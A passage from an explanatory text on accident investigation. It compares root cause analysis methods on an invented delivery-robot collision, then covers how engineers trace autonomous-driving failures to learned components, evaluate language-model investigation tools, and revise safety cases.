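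The method may suit factories better than accidents. *Root Cause Analysis* (Ladkin, 2012) gives the example of a production line on which only 80 percent of items pass inspection. Engineers can correct a suspected cause and soon see whether the pass rate rises. If it doesn't, they can try another chain of causes. A robot company can't wait for more cyclists to be injured to learn whether it followed the right chain.

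### A fault tree

To draw a fault tree, an investigator begins with the unwanted event and works down through the combinations of faults that could produce it. Each branching point is a gate. An OR gate means that any one of the faults below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur. For a robot about to cross in front of a cyclist, a simple tree looks like this:

- The robot hits the cyclist (OR)
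  - The brakes fail
  - The robot receives no command to stop (AND)
    - The camera misses the cyclist
    - No radar warning reaches the planning software (OR)
      - The radar misses the cyclist
      - The filter discards the radar detection

The investigator then looks for the smallest combinations of faults that are enough to cause the collision. There are three: brake failure, a camera miss combined with a radar miss, and a camera miss combined with the filter. The filter discards every detection that the camera hasn't confirmed, so the third combination occurs whenever the camera misses a cyclist. The robot therefore detects cyclists no more reliably than it would with the camera alone.

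Probabilities show how much this matters. Suppose that at dusk the camera misses 1 cyclist in 50, the radar misses 1 in 20, and the brakes fail once in 100,000 stops. With the filter, the chance of a collision at each such crossing is about

1/50 + 1/100,000 ≈ 2 percent

Without the filter, if the two sensors' misses are independent, it is about

(1/50 × 1/20) + 1/100,000 ≈ 0.1 percent

Removing the filter makes a collision about 20 times less likely, whereas halving the camera's misses through retraining would only halve the risk. The investigator would recommend letting the radar act alone, perhaps by slowing the robot near cycle paths so that it doesn't stop for every bin. The true benefit would be smaller if heavy rain impaired both sensors at once, which it could.

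The investigator put only technical faults in the fault tree. It could also include "the company operates the robot in lighting conditions in which it wasn't tested", but nobody has a sensible probability for that, and people who want a numerical answer tend to leave out causes without one.

### A Why-Because graph

Why-Because Analysis applies the but-for test systematically. Investigators list the facts and ask of each possible cause whether the effect could have happened without it. If not, they draw an arrow from the cause to the effect. They then check for omissions by asking whether the listed causes, taken together, make the effect inevitable. Part of the robot's graph, written as a table, is:

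| Effect | Necessary causes |
|---|---|
| The robot hit the cyclist | It crossed the path just as she arrived; it received no command to stop |
| It received no command to stop | The camera missed her; the filter discarded the radar detection |
| The filter discarded the radar detection | The camera missed her; engineers had added the filter in July |
| The robot was crossing at dusk | A customer placed an order at 16:10; the company had extended its hours |
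| The company extended its hours without a safety review | The manager wanted evening orders; the review procedure covered only software |

The check for omissions leads the investigator to add the longer hours to the list of causes. The customer's order alone did not make the robot's trip at dusk inevitable, since before October the company would have refused it. An investigator who has listed only the order therefore has to look for the missing cause.

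The remote supervisor does not belong in the graph, because the collision could still have happened even if he had been watching the right screen. Video delay and his reaction time would have used up most of the two seconds. Strictly, the sparse training data does not belong there either, because a network trained on plenty of dusk images could still have missed this cyclist. An investigator can include the data by changing the effect from "the network missed her" to "the network missed 1 cyclist in 50 at dusk", which better data would probably have prevented.

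Although the graph does not determine where to intervene, a team looking at this one would probably notice that the company had put the robot into conditions nobody had tested. The team would recommend a safety review of every change to the hours, places or weather in which the robots work, and a return to the old hours until that review is complete.

### CAST

Leveson developed CAST because she thinks even a complete chain of events can leave out the most important causes. One of her examples is the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed at least 2,000 people. The company and the Indian government blamed the worker who had washed out some pipes. But managers had switched off the refrigeration that kept the chemical stable and raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11 to 20 degrees to match. They had also eliminated the job of the supervisor who should have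 overseen the washing. Under those conditions, some other event would eventually have started a leak if the washing had not.

An investigator using CAST still sets out the events, then defines the hazard and the system involved. The central step is to describe the safety control structure, meaning all the people and equipment that should have kept the hazard under control, and the instructions and information that pass between them. The investigator examines the physical process first and then each higher level, before looking at how the parts communicated and how the system drifted towards greater risk. The robot's hazard is entering a cycle path when a cyclist is close. Its control structure might look like this:

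| Controller | Responsibility | Why control was inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's software | Stop for cyclists | The filter's designers assumed that the camera missed very few cyclists, which was true in daylight |
| Remote supervisor | Intervene when a robot makes a mistake | He had twelve video feeds and no alarm |
| Operations manager | Keep robots within tested conditions | Nobody had told her that the tests covered only daylight |
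| Customer service | Pass on reports of danger | The complaint form had categories only for late, damaged and missing deliveries |
| City council | Set limits on the service | The permit covered speed and weight but not hours |

The supervisor is included again because the company was relying on a control that could not work. The complaints are included for the first time because they contained information that could have led someone to prevent the collision, although they did not directly cause it.

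The July filter and the October change of hours each seemed reasonable to the people who made them, but the combination was unsafe. The filter was tolerable while robots worked only in daylight, and the longer hours might have been tolerable with a radar that could stop the robot. An investigator using CAST would recommend making one person responsible for the operating conditions, giving schedulers a list of what the engineers have tested, and sending every complaint about danger to those engineers.

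### What each correction would achieve

The four investigations lead to corrections that work at different speeds and against different failures. Suppose the company makes only one of them, and that snow falls for the first time in January:

| Method | Correction | Dusk next week | First snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five whys | Record cyclists at dusk and retrain | No change until the new network is ready | Little help |
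| Fault tree | Let the radar slow the robot | Far fewer collisions once the change is tested | Helps if snow covers the camera but not the radar |
| Why-Because graph | Restore the old hours and review changes to operating conditions | No collisions, because the robots are indoors | May not help, since nobody at the company decides to have snow |
| CAST | Assign responsibility and pass on complaints | Little immediate effect | Reports of near misses reach engineers within days |

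A sensible company would shorten the hours immediately, change the filter and then work on the other corrections. A skilled team could reach all of them by any of the methods if it kept investigating, though five whys would need several chains. An invented case can't show how much the methods differ in practice. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* notes that few studies have compared the methods' usefulness, and that the two it cites mainly examined what the methods' models can represent, not how well investigators find causes with them.

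### What IEC 62740 asks for

The international standard IEC 62740, *Root cause analysis (RCA)* (2015), sets out five steps that a root-cause process should include: initiation, establishing facts, analysis, validation and presentation of results. It describes the strengths and limitations of many techniques and gives criteria for choosing between them, without recommending one over the others. The techniques include five whys (listed as "the 'why' method"), fault trees and Why-Because Analysis. The standard also covers STAMP, the accident model on which CAST is based.

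Validation is probably the easiest step to neglect. In the robot case, engineers could test the fault tree at little cost by replaying the recorded sensor data with the filter switched off and seeing whether the robot stops. If it doesn't, the fault tree is wrong about the filter.

IEC limits the standard to events that have already happened and excludes assigning responsibility or liability. The standard covers good outcomes as well as bad ones. A company could use it to find out why one depot's robots have half as many near misses as those at its other depots, which might be as instructive as investigating another collision.

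### Cause codes and trends

Investigations written as free text are hard to count. The U.S. Department of Energy lets its sites choose their own methods but has them report causes using a common tree of codes. The tree has seven branches: design, equipment, human performance, management, communication, training and other problems. The code A1B2C01, for example, means a design problem (A1) in the design output (B2) because its scope was inadequate (C01). This code includes designs that did not consider all possible scenarios.

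Several codes would fit the robot's collision. The unreviewed change of hours is A4B5C04 (inadequate assessment of a change's risks). The effect of the longer hours on the July filter is A4B5C05 (unconsidered interactions between systems). The complaints that never reached an engineer could be A5B4C01 (poor communication between work groups).

The codes become useful when a company has many incidents. Suppose it investigates 50 a year, and codes for badly managed change appear in 5 of them one year and 15 the next. The incidents may involve different robots and cities, and each may have seemed like bad luck to the people who investigated it. The count shows that the company should examine how it manages change.

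Revising the codes can break such a series. In 2024 the department retired 12 codes for human error and added 18. It kept the descriptions of the old codes and suggested possible equivalents so analysts can still use older data. But some retired codes correspond to several new ones, so comparisons across the revision will be approximate.

A company that builds learned components would have to extend the tree, because the tree has no code for unrepresentative training data. The "training deficiency" branch covers staff training, so using it to record the lack of dusk images in the robot's training data would wrongly suggest that employees needed training.

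### "Inadequate requirements"

The choice of codes can also determine which cause appears most common. Johnson and Holloway compare two studies of software bug reports. Vinter analysed more than 1,000 reports and attributed 24 percent to problems with requirements. Beizer had earlier analysed more than 16,000 and attributed only 8 percent to them. Johnson and Holloway doubt that Beizer's projects, which the US government funded, were so much better at writing requirements. They argue that the figures differ because Vinter used nine top-level categories while Beizer used several dozen, and more bugs end up under requirements when there are few categories.

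"Inadequate requirements" is an especially tempting category because it fits almost any failure. After the collision, anyone can say that the requirements should have included reliable detection of cyclists at dusk. If they did include it, they should have specified the distance, and if they specified the distance, they should have covered cyclists in dark clothing. Johnson and Holloway paraphrase the underlying reasoning as an assumption that engineers would have fixed the problem if they had known about it, so there must have been a failure to capture requirements. ISO 21448's "insufficiency of specification" could become a similar catch-all.

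The airliner engine illustrates the danger. The controller's programmers had filled unused memory with ones, some of which changed to zeros and made one channel shut down. An investigator could call this a requirements failure, because nobody had required the right protection against memory errors, or equally a mistake in design or testing. Both channels also used the same type of resistor, whose solder joints were vulnerable to repeated heating and cooling. About three weeks later the aircraft's other engine lost power, and inspectors found cracked joints in both channels of its controller, which better memory requirements would not have fixed. The manufacturer eventually changed the memory, the fault warnings and the circuit boards.

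Johnson and Holloway do not deny that bad requirements cause accidents. A reasonable rule is to accept a diagnosis of bad requirements only if the investigator can name a step the team should have taken with the information it had, such as checking the hours of service against the hours of the test recordings.

### Three criticisms of root cause analysis

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) first argues that the name implies a single root cause, or a small number of them, and so encourages investigators to write a simple linear story. This assumes that accidents usually have several interacting causes, which is well supported, and that the name influences what investigators write, which is harder to establish. The U.S. Department of Energy, for instance, uses the term in the plural. Even so, an investigator whose form has one box for "root cause" will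 probably enter only one.

Peerally and colleagues' main example is a cataract operation in which a surgeon implanted the wrong lens. The hospital found that there had been two lenses in the operating room and that the double check had failed. It responded with a new protocol making the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, along with training, better documentation and a poster. A year later another patient at the hospital received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had chosen it. The hospital had found true causes, but its corrections mostly relied on people being more careful. Peerally and colleagues report that hospital investigators tend to settle for such weak measures, and that estimates of the share of recommendations hospitals carry out range from 45 to 70 percent.

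Hindsight also makes warning signs look obvious, so people judge those who missed them too harshly. Suppose the two complaints about the robots were among 600 messages that customer service received that fortnight, including 40 about robots blocking doorways. An investigator who reads only those two complaints after the collision will conclude that the staff were careless, while one who reads all 600 messages will see why the staff missed them and is more likely to recommend a better way of sorting complaints. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* lists hindsight bias as a common trap, along with "root cause seduction", the comforting assumption that there is one root cause and that removing it restores control.

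The most general criticism is that investigators find what they look for. Every method rests on a model of how accidents happen, and investigators tend to record only what fits the model. In the robot example, the complaints were in the facts from the start, but only CAST gave the investigator a way to include them in the analysis. Knowing about the bias does not remove it. Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson (2022), in *A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)*, argue that even ultra-safe organisations can systematically neglect some issues because of gaps in their methods or pressures on the people using them.

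Supporters of Why-Because Analysis claim that different groups using it reach more or less the same causal conclusions, apart from differences in the facts they start with. *Checking and Comparison of WB-Graphs* (Ladkin, 2005) reports this claim and develops ways of comparing the groups' graphs to check it. If the claim is true, the arrows in a graph are more than opinions. But differences in the starting facts matter a lot, because a team that leaves the complaints off its list of facts can't connect them to anything.

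Investigators can still establish some causes. *Reconstructing Past Events* (Wang, 2020) examines five US air-crash investigations and identifies three ways investigators reasoned from effects back to causes. One is to look for other effects that a suspected cause should have produced. If a dirty lens had hidden the cyclist, for example, the camera's other images from that minute should be blurred too. One of the five investigations, into the 1991 crash of United Flight 585, at first reached no conclusion. Investigators resolved it only after a second crash and a non-fatal incident gave them more evidence. This is a good reason to compare incidents, which Peerally and colleagues want hospitals to do much more.

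### A choice of where to intervene

Defenders of the term "root cause" can accept most of these criticisms. Peerally and colleagues call root cause analysis promising and want to improve it, and Patient Safety Solutions' *Trolling the RCA* (2017), a consultancy's response to their paper, defends the method's use in hospitals. The best defence of the term is that a root cause is a practical choice. Investigators choose the cause whose correction would prevent the most harm for the effort, without claiming that it is more real than the others. The U.S. Department of Energy's definition is close to this view because it is based on what would prevent recurrence.

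By this definition, a root cause need not be the deepest cause. In the hospital case, Card would choose a bar-code reader over a better-designed wristband printer. The reader prevents a nurse from giving medicine until it has matched the patient. Because it acts close to the harm, it blocks many causal chains at once. Changing the hospital's culture could do more good overall, but it would be much harder. The robot's radar change resembles the bar-code reader.

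A practical choice also has to account for side effects. Card tells how an entomologist traced the grime on the Lincoln Memorial to midges that flew into its walls when the lights came on at sunset. Turning the lights on an hour later cut the number of midges by about 85 percent. But tourists who had come to take photographs complained every day, and the old lighting schedule returned even though the diagnosis was right.

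This defence has a weakness, because a practical choice of where to intervene can easily become a convenient one. McDonnell Douglas, for example, chose to intervene with the baggage handlers. Peerally and colleagues describe teams that stop at a "cause of mutual convenience", leaving out causes that the organisation feels unable to address. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg, 2010) also examines how factors other than the causes found shape the recommendations.

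As a safeguard, Card suggests identifying all the key hazards behind an incident and either addressing each one or deliberately accepting it. The robot company's record would list the filter, the training data, the hours, the supervisor's workload and the lost complaints, each with a correction or a reason for not making one. If the company decided that twelve video feeds per supervisor were acceptable, someone would have to write down why, and the next investigator could judge whether the reason had been good.

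## Tracing a failure to a learned component

In the earlier example of the man with the shopping trolley, an investigator might report that the perception network classified him as a stationary object. That describes the failure but isn't yet a cause, because the team can't correct a wrong output directly. It needs to know whether to add training images, correct labels, recalibrate a camera or rewrite a requirement.

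A failure in a module that uses learned models can come from its hand-written code. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug in Baidu's Apollo driving software. A car had room to overtake a nearly stationary vehicle but stayed behind it, because the prediction module predicted that the vehicle would get in the way. The fault was in a filter that programmers had written to discard unlikely paths. It also discarded likely ones, and the module then chose from the paths that were left. An investigator might well have blamed one of the module's learned models, but retraining the models would not have fixed the filter. The developers fixed it by changing one condition in a module of more than 29,000 lines.

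### Burton's causal model

Burton adapts the older chain of fault, error and failure to machine learning:

1. A cause, such as limited training data, leaves an insufficiency in the trained model.
2. Certain inputs, the triggering conditions, expose the insufficiency.
3. The model produces a wrong output.
4. The software that checks or filters the output fails to compensate, and the system does something unsafe.

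"The model got it wrong" describes only the third step. The investigator still has to find what caused the error earlier and which later check should have caught it.

Tracing an error to its cause is hard because different causes can produce the same error. In Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector, the network may miss pedestrians because it is too sensitive to small changes in the image, which can be remedied by training it on deliberately disturbed images. It may also miss them because it generalises poorly from training data that wasn't specified well enough, in which case the remedy is a more balanced training set. If the detector reports pedestrians who aren't there, it may have learned a coincidence in the training data, or the world may have changed since training. Burton lists no design-time remedy for such a change, only software that recognises unfamiliar inputs during operation.

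The model covers networks that learn from labelled examples. Burton leaves faults in the computer that runs the network to ordinary functional safety, and does not examine missing requirements in detail. An investigator has to add both to the list of possible causes.

### Seven suspects and their tests

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | Compare the output with the written requirement | The network met the requirement and the car still failed |
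| Gap in training data | Retrain with extra examples of the suspected kind, and separately with as many ordinary ones | Only the suspected kind helps |
| Wrong labels | Have people relabel the relevant images without seeing the old labels, then retrain | Corrected labels help without any new images |
| Training choices | Retrain on the same data with, say, a higher image resolution | The failure rate falls although the data are the same |
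| Changed environment | Run the network on older recordings from the same streets | It does well on old recordings and badly on new ones |
| Bad integration | Run the network on the original camera data on a development computer | The output is right there but was wrong in the car |
| A monitor that did not trigger | Feed the recorded data to the monitor alone | It accepts data that it should reject |

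It makes sense to start with the quickest tests. Running the network on a development computer may take minutes, and can show that the car supplied images with the wrong brightness or at the wrong moment. Retraining can take days or weeks. The failure may have more than one cause, so the remaining tests are worth running even after one test finds a cause.

A silent monitor explains why a wrong output led to a failure, though not why the output was wrong. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in safety-argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, divide a monitor into guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. An investigator can ask which guard should have reacted to the man with the trolley. If the monitor relies on the network's own confidence, it may have stayed silent because the network was overconfident. By Burton's standard, detections with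 a confidence of 0.8 should be correct about 80 percent of the time, which engineers can check by counting the correct ones.

### Preserving and replaying the log

An investigator first copies the log, along with the network and settings that the car was using, and then finds the time of the fault in the log. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty of finding this time for Volvo's driverless haulage trucks. People often write the incident ticket after the truck has stopped, so the time on it can be several minutes late, but automated analysis needs the time of the fault to within a few seconds. The paper's software searches the log for the last moment of normal operation and the first error.

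Engineers can then replay the log in two ways. In an open-loop replay, they feed the recorded sensor data to the software, and its new decisions do not affect the data that follows. This can show whether the network makes the same mistake again. In a closed-loop replay, a simulator moves the car according to the new decisions and generates matching sensor data. Only a closed-loop replay can show whether the car would have hit the man. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) cites evidence that open-loop results do not necessarily correlate with actual driving quality.

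The next step is to check that the same failure recurs, and another collision is not enough to show that. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a recurring symptom from a recurring mechanism. A replay in which the car detects the man but brakes too late ends in a collision, as does one in which it never brakes, but investigating the first would lead the team to the wrong component.

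If the failure doesn't recur, the team may have run too few replays. A failure that occurs in 5 percent of replays has a 36 percent chance of never appearing in a set of 20. The team would need 59 replays for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

The simulator may also have left out whatever triggered the failure, such as low sun on a wet road. Engineers can check this by comparing the network's output on the recorded images with its output on simulated images of the same scene. If it misses the man in 40 of 50 recorded frames but only 3 of 50 simulated ones, the defect is still there and the simulation leaves out the conditions that trigger it. One remedy is to build the simulation from the driving log. NeuroNCAP uses a neural network to turn a log into realistic images from positions that the car never occupied. If that fails too, the team can stage the scene on a track. A failure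 that nobody can reproduce should stay open in the records as unexplained, because a replay can fail due to a flaw in the simulator even when the car has a defect.

### Replacing one component's output

Once the failure recurs, engineers can replace one component's output with the true values and see whether the car still fails. A simulator provides the true position of every object. For a real log, people can label the objects by hand, and the later part of the log shows where each one went. *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (2020) used a related technique, replacing the outputs of both perception and prediction with simulated ones to test the planner.

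The component with the largest error is not necessarily the cause of a failure, because an error's size is a poor guide to its effect. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) found perception errors that looked harmless on common measures but made the planner fail. Errors also pass from one component to the next. *MoDitector* (2025) therefore judges a planner by whether its path hits objects that perception has reported, so hitting a pedestrian that perception missed does not count as a planner error.

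### A hundred replays of one crossing

The following results for the trolley case are invented. In the original incident the man jumped back, but in the simulation he keeps walking. The engineers run each version 100 times with small random changes in timing and sensor noise.

| Perception | Prediction | Collisions in 100 replays |
|---|---|---|
| The car's own | The car's own | 80 |
| True values | The car's own | 10 |
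| The car's own | True values | 75 |

Perfect perception prevents 70 of the 80 collisions. The 95 percent confidence interval for this reduction is about 60 to 80 percentage points, so perception errors clearly matter in this scene. Perfect prediction reduces collisions by only 5 points, with an interval from a 17-point reduction to a 7-point increase, so it may have no effect. The team would need about 1,100 replays of each version to have a good chance of detecting a real 5-point difference.

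The prediction software may still be defective. If perception lists the man as a stationary object, the prediction software may never predict a pedestrian's path for him, however good it is, so the team should also replace both outputs at once. Suppose that 2 of 100 replays then end in collision. With perception corrected, perfect prediction cuts collisions from 10 to 2, so the prediction software probably has a defect that the perception errors were hiding.

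Perfect perception can also make the detector look worse than it is. If a parked van hid the man until the last second, the true values would include him anyway, and collisions would fall even though no detector could have found him. The engineers should supply only objects that the car's sensors could have detected. Even then, true values are more accurate than any real detector's output, so a planner that is safe only with perfect input also has a weakness.

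This doesn't show why perception failed, because the substitution replaced the camera, its calibration, the network and the code that combines the sensors all at once. Engineers can narrow down the cause by correcting one property at a time. If correcting only the man's classification cuts collisions to 12, and correcting only his position leaves 79, the misclassification is the main cause. But a gap in the training data, wrong labels, low image resolution or a badly adjusted camera could each have produced it.

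### Varying the scene

To find the triggering condition, engineers change the scene while keeping the software the same. Suppose collisions fall from 80 to 8 when they remove a trolley from the scene, but only to 60 when they change the time from dusk to midday. The trolley matters much more than the light, so it is worth checking how many trolleys are in the training data.

When a scene contains many objects, what is enough to reproduce a failure may differ from what must change to avoid it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction and gives an example in which a simulated car with a neural controller hits obstacle 6 on a crowded track. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 alone are enough to reproduce the crash. Removing obstacle 3 from the full track doesn't prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and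 6 are also enough, but removing 1 and 3 together does.

If two objects would each make the car stop, removing objects one at a time would miss both, because the car would still stop for the other one. The but-for test fails for the same reason when two defects are each sufficient. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) instead adds each object separately to an empty scene, which reveals both. But that method would find nothing on Yaacov's track, where it takes three obstacles together to cause the crash.

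Testing every combination of obstacles quickly becomes impractical, since 15 obstacles have 32,768 subsets. Yaacov and colleagues rank obstacles by their estimated influence and try the most likely combinations first. On tracks with 15 to 19 obstacles, their search took between 52 and 2,305 simulation runs. The method assumes that the same scene always gives the same result, so if a failure occurs only 80 times in 100, engineers would have to repeat every run.

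### Retraining with and without the suspect data

The most direct test of a suspicion about training data is to change the data and train again. Suppose the team trains five networks on each of four training sets, then tests them on 500 recordings of people with trolleys that it kept out of training:

| Training set | Average number missed out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Original | 100 |
| Original with corrected labels | 92 |
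| Original plus 2,000 ordinary pedestrians | 95 |
| Original plus 2,000 people with trolleys | 30 |

The team needs to train several networks on each set because training is partly random. If the five original networks miss between 88 and 112 people, results of 92 and 95 could easily be due to chance, but a result of 30 could not. The images of ordinary pedestrians are a control, which lets the team tell whether the trolley images helped or whether any 2,000 extra images would have.

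These results are strong evidence of a gap in the training data. Training choices could also have contributed, since extra images can compensate for a low resolution that makes trolleys and people hard to tell apart. To check this, the team would have to vary the resolution as well.

If the team suspects that the network learned something false from certain images, it should train a new network from scratch without them. For example, the network might have learned from pictures of supermarket car parks that anything next to a trolley is parked. As a control, the team should also train a network with the same number of images removed at random. Continuing to train the old network on new images takes less computation than starting again, but it tests whether new data can mask the problem and is weaker evidence about whether the old data caused it. With either method, the team needs further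 tests to show that the retrained network is fit for release.

### ACAV and ROCAS

Researchers have automated parts of this procedure, mostly for systems with separate components. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that cuts a crash recording down to the relevant seconds and compares what the car predicted and planned with what happened next. In one crash, the car correctly predicted another vehicle's path and decided to yield only when it was travelling at 39 km/h and was less than 14 metres away, which was too late to avoid the collision.

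Sun and colleagues tested ACAV on 110 recordings of simulated crashes involving Apollo. ACAV found causes for 103 of the crashes, and the other seven were minor scratches. But it listed "vehicle out of control" as a cause in all 103, because every crash took place in rain or snow, so that cause doesn't help an engineer tell the crashes apart.

They also inserted eight known faults into Apollo and collected 1,206 more crashes. ACAV identified the right cause in 96 percent of the crashes due to prediction faults and 86 percent of those due to planning faults. The inserted faults were crude; one made the software treat every other road user as safe to ignore. The test also counted the longest-lasting problem as the main cause, which could give the wrong cause if a network misclassified someone for half a second while the car skidded for three. None of ACAV's five types of cause is a perception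 error, so it has no category for the case of the man with the trolley.

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the full procedure. It replays a crash in a simulator and searches for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents it. It then compares the messages between components in the two runs to find which component first behaved differently. Finally, it searches that component's settings for a change that also prevents the crash. A search across all 1,114 of Apollo's settings found nothing in 12 hours. Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, with causes that earlier studies had confirmed. It found the responsible setting for ten types. The other two had no responsible setting because they came from missing features, such as a way to avoid a vehicle approaching from the side.

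One of the ten shows how such a result can mislead. A research system called LAV stopped suddenly on a roundabout behind a red truck. Its learned braking model estimated a probability of about 0.2 that it should brake, probably because the truck looked a little like a red light, and the software braked at anything above 0.1. ROCAS identified the threshold as the cause because raising it prevented the stop, but a better braking model would also have prevented it. In another type of accident, LAV stopped for the wrong traffic light, and ROCAS raised the same threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, a setting that might cause the car to drive through real red lights.

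Feng and colleagues checked for new hazards using 200 slightly altered versions of the original scenes, and every new setting did better than the old one. But scenes in which the car should not have braked are a poor test of whether it still brakes when it should. The researchers acknowledge that a person must still work out why a setting matters, and that ROCAS can help tune settings but not fix them.

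Both tools started from simulated accidents, so neither had to reproduce a real one. Feng and colleagues explain that companies usually treat data on real accidents as proprietary.

### Language models as investigators

Several newer tools use language models to write the causal analysis. A fluent explanation can be wrong, so the value of studies on these tools depends heavily on how the researchers checked the explanations.

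Zheng and colleagues' tool, HINT, proposes faulty components and tests each proposal against the recording. It tries to separate the source of an error from its later effects and from another component's compensation for it. One model then works out from the design documents, without seeing the code, what the code should do, and HINT compares this with the code to find differences. For real Apollo bugs, the faulty class (a unit of code) was among HINT's top five suspects in 77.8 percent of cases. When the documents are incomplete, the model infers the intended behaviour, so HINT could report a difference from a requirement that never existed.

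Seegers and colleagues tested their system on 12 real incidents with Volvo's trucks. Four language-model agents analyse the same evidence separately, using fault trees, five whys and similar methods, code tracing, and a review of recent code changes. Only a fifth agent reads any cause suggested by the person who reported the incident. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of failures in cloud computing, found that agents rarely abandon an early theory even when the evidence contradicts it, and Seegers and colleagues designed their system to avoid this weakness.

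In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeat runs it drove onto the edge. The person who reported it noticed that the truck had briefly exceeded its speed limit and blamed the speed control. The actual cause was that the software checked for undrivable ground only below a certain speed, so it stopped checking when the truck sped up and missed the edge. In a system of several agents, one that had not seen the reporter's theory found this cause, but the system ranked it third because no other agent agreed. A single agent with the same model and tools followed the reporter's theory in all three of its answers. In a different incident, only the agent that had read the reporter's theory found the defect, so discarding such theories would also be a mistake.

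The researchers checked the answers in three ways, and the results differed:

| Check | Incidents passed, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| One of the top three answers named a file that the real fix changed | 10 |
| First engineer accepted one of the top three explanations | 9 |
| Second engineer accepted one | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra accepted one | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 accepted one | 9 |

The single agent named the right file in 8 incidents, at a median cost of $0.94 against $8.69. With only 12 incidents, a difference of two could be chance. The disagreement between the engineers is more important, because if Seegers and colleagues had asked only one of them, they would have reported either a good system or a poor one. Both engineers knew the real fix and used the same written scale, and the stricter one accepted nothing that the other had rejected. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged explanations that it had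 written itself. In three incidents the system identified the right file or module but neither engineer accepted its explanation, so finding the right place in the code doesn't prove that the analysis is correct.

Cao and colleagues test explanations by experiment. A language model proposes why a simulated failure happened and suggests new scenes that should fail in the same way. The researchers run those scenes, and people judge whether the mechanism is the same. Compared with asking the model for scenes directly, this method raised the share of scenes with clearly the same mechanism by 6.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When borderline cases were included, the gain was 10.6 points, which is probably not due to chance. The improvement is modest, but this is a better check than asking another model whether the explanation sounds right.

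Most evidence that these tools work comes from ordinary code. The Volvo defects that Seegers and colleagues describe include geometry errors and wrong conditions, and each had a known fix in the code. Their system starts by looking for anomalies in the log, and they warn that it can miss a wrong value that stays within its usual range. A neural network produces such a value when it wrongly reports, with high confidence, a stationary object at the kerb.

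### Systems trained end to end

If a single network turns camera images into a path, engineers can't repeat the hundred-replay experiment. Even if the network also lists objects, correcting the list may change nothing, because the path may not depend on it. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) note in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* that many existing debugging methods assume access to separate components. In such an end-to-end system, ROCAS can identify the object that triggered the accident but not a responsible component or setting. *EMPERROR* (2024) tests planners by feeding them realistic perception errors. With an end-to-end system, it would have to imitate the network's internal features instead.

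Engineers can still replay the log, vary the scene and retrain. Yaacov and colleagues' method needs only a system that engineers can run repeatedly. *What Do They See?* (2026) applies the same idea to real camera images. It erases single objects from photographs of 210 driving scenes, fills in the background, and measures how the path planned by the Alpamayo 1 model changes across 3,062 pairs of images. It then traces the effects through the model's layers and finds that the part that produces the path can amplify small differences.

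Another approach is probing, in which researchers train a small model to read a particular fact from the network's internal values. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) used probes to look for predictions of where nearby vehicles would go next. Networks that drove well overall often failed to form these predictions in time during near-collisions. An investigator can use probes to partly replace the missing prediction output. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it.

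One way to test whether an object affected the driving is to remove it from a simulated scene and measure how the driving changes. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) uses this test to challenge the practice of judging what mattered from the network's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to a calculation. If a driving model also produces written explanations, they need the same check.

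For the man with the trolley, these methods could show that the trolley triggers the failure and that more recordings of trolleys reduce it. That may be enough to choose a correction, but it would not show whether the network failed to recognise him as a pedestrian or recognised him and predicted that he would wait.

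## How a failure exposes a false claim in the safety case

Replays and retraining can show that a gap in the training data made the car miss the man with the shopping trolley, and engineers can then fill the gap. But the safety case also contained an argument that the car would yield to pedestrians, which reviewers had accepted before the car carried any passengers. If the developer corrects only the network, the argument is still wrong, and other claims may depend on it. *Failure Analysis and the Safety-Case Lifecycle* (Greenwell, Strunk and Knight, 2004) warns that it is potentially dangerous to keep operating a system after a failure without reassessing its safety argument, even when engineers have corrected the immediate cause.

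### From the failure to the argument

The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The safety case claims that a certain kind of failure will not happen in certain conditions, or will happen no more often than a stated rate.
2. Failures of that kind have happened in those conditions.
3. If the claim were true, so many failures would be very unlikely.
4. So the claim is probably false.
5. The developer inferred the claim from evidence and assumptions. So some of the evidence or an assumption is wrong, or together they gave the claim less support than the developer thought.

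Step 3 matters only for claims that allow some failures. A claim that the doors never open while the car is moving is false if a door opens even once during a drive while the car is in motion. Most claims about learned components state a rate, and one failure is rarely enough to show that such a claim is false.

Step 5 has an exception, because the developer may have been unlucky. Safety arguments are inductive, so careful testing and sound reasoning will sometimes lead to a false claim. A developer who makes 100 claims, each with a 95 percent chance of being true, should expect about five to be false. The safety case needs correcting either way, but a mistake in the reasoning is much more likely than bad luck to have affected other claims too.

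### Failures that leave the claim standing

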